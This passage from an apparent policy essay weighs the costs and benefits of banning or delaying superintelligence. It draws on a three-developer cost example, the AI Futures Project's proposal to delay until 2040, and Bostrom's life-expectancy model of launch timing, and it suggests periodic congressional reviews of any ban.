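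The precursor list works like the margin in a safe minimum standard, because regulators would struggle to stop a company at the exact moment its system became superintelligent. A wider margin forbids more systems that would have done no harm, which is the complaint in Reason's headline. Unlike a safe minimum standard, a ban makes no exception when the cost of compliance is too high.

In the three-developer example, a budget of zero would cost $300 billion, nine times as much as a budget of 19, and removing the last unit of risk alone would cost $30 billion. That $30 billion is worth paying if a unit does $80 billion of harm, but it is far too much if a unit does $3.4 billion. The example also assumes that all three developers comply. If one moved abroad and carried on, the others would pay for a ban that left 10 units of risk in place.

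Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, rather than banning it permanently. The project would do this by slowing research, making companies more open about their work and spreading power among more companies and countries.

Besides reducing profits, delay could deprive people of longer lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die without some medical revolution, and superintelligence might bring one. Suppose a person expects to live 40 more years without it and 1,000 more years if it arrives safely. Launching it then raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of immediate death is below 96%. Bostrom finds that even high chances of catastrophe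 are often worth accepting. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to move quickly to AI of roughly human ability and then pause briefly before using it fully.

The 96% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching, but a government can also launch later. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of those alive. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay saves more of the people now living than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The AI Futures Project expects regulation to reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan assumes that a one-year pause would achieve the same reduction, in which case delay would save far more lives than it would lose. If the starting risk is 1%, as in Jones's baseline, a year's delay would have to remove about three quarters of that risk to save more lives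 than it loses.

Bostrom counts only people who already exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the online version of the paper, he cautions that other important factors would affect the best date overall. Giving weight to future generations favours a longer wait, because they would lose everything to extinction and little to a delay of a few years. Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the acceleration he sees in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

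The same reasoning applies to how long a ban should last. The first year of delay may improve safety a great deal and the twentieth very little, while people keep dying of diseases that better AI might have cured. Congress could require reviews at fixed dates, with evidence on how much safety research had achieved since the last one, and lift the ban when another year would no longer improve safety enough to justify the delay.
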